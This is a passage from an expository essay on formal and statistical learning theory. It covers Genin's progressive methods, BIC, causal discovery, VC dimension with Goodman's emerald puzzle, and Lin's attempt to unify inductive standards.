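The researchers are less likely to discover that the drug works with seven patients than with five, so they would do better to ignore two of the seven. Genin describes a larger case in which a second team tries to replicate a 100-patient study with 150 patients, but is less likely to succeed than the first team was.

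Perfect progress isn't always possible, so Genin allows small setbacks. For example, a method is progressive to within 5% if its chance of giving the true answer never falls by more than five percentage points as the sample grows. Genin proves that in typical problems such methods exist for any tolerance above zero, and that all of them follow a statistical version of Occam's razor. Kelly and Genin had earlier only conjectured that suitable methods generally exist.

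BIC shows why the razor is necessary. If a mean is exactly zero, a researcher who uses BIC with 25 readings has a 7% chance of wrongly concluding that it isn't. If the mean is really 0.001, samples of 25 look almost the same, so the researcher still has a 7% chance of concluding that the mean isn't zero, which is now the right answer. At 10,000 readings that chance has fallen to 0.3%, and it doesn't reach one half until about 17 million. This setback of nearly seven points occurs because BIC chooses the complex answer too often in small samples. Any consistent method that errs towards complexity by more than the tolerance will suffer a similar setback when the truth is complex but only just.

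Genin applies the result to causal diagrams, for which earlier methods were only pointwise consistent. The new methods find the set of diagrams that imply the same pattern of independence among the variables, with bounded setbacks. The bound applies to the chance of getting the whole pattern right, so it is compatible with Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's proof that causal arrows can keep reversing. While the pattern is still wrong, any arrow can reverse, including one on which a government has based a policy.

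Stronger guarantees are possible in some special cases. Genin and Mayo-Wilson showed in 2020 that if effects are linear, the noise is not normally distributed and there are no hidden common causes, a method can find the direction of a cause while keeping its chance of error below any chosen bound at every sample size. That comes close to the short-run confidence that Fitzpatrick wanted. In 2021 Genin showed that such a bound is impossible if there may be hidden common causes. Genin and three colleagues have also submitted a paper on testing hypotheses with measurements of finite precision.

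These results largely answer the charge that Kelly's argument works only when evidence is conclusive, but they add an assumption that the original theorem did not need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the statistical analysis usually treats observations as independent draws from one distribution, and that the mathematics is much harder otherwise. Kelly's followers therefore now rely on the same kind of sample as learning theorists, though they use it to look for the true theory.

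### Where the two learning theories agree

In 2009 Daniel Steel argued that statistical and formal learning theory are closer than they seem. Both favour theories that are easier to test, and their recommendations are identical for a certain class of problems, which includes Goodman's puzzle about the emeralds.

A researcher who prefers low VC dimension and one who wants to minimise changes of mind will both choose "all emeralds are green" while every emerald observed so far is green. That is a single hypothesis, so it can't produce both possible labelings of even one emerald, and its VC dimension is zero. The hypotheses that emeralds turn blue at some date can together label any one emerald either way, depending on the date. They can't make an earlier emerald blue and a later one green, so their VC dimension is one.

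Statistical learning theory and Kelly's method both favor green, but for different reasons, and the statistical reason is weaker here than it looks. A risk bound covers only emeralds examined on dates drawn from the same distribution as the sample. If the whole sample comes from before 2050, the bound doesn't cover any emerald on which "green" and "blue from 2050" disagree. Capacity also depends on how the researcher groups hypotheses into classes, and "blue from 2050" has a VC dimension of zero in a class by itself. Counting retractions puts green first under any grouping, as long as the change to blue could also come at any later date.

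Lin sees a deeper connection between the two fields, which *Convergence to the Truth* places in a single tradition that judges methods by whether they reach the truth. Learning theorists look for the most accurate rule available, and the question of which rule is most accurate has a true answer. In *Unified Inductive Logic*, Lin (2024) argues that one principle can justify standards that formal learning theorists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers had each assumed.

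Lin argues elsewhere that a method should meet the highest standard achievable for the question at hand. This would explain why the two fields ask for different guarantees. For a class of finite VC dimension, a researcher can know in advance how much data is enough, so learning theorists rightly insist on knowing this. Nobody can know it when choosing between a line and a parabola, so Kelly asks for a weaker guarantee. Sterkenburg's argument from ends to means has the same form.

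Lin's proposal narrows the divide over method, but the two fields still ask different questions.
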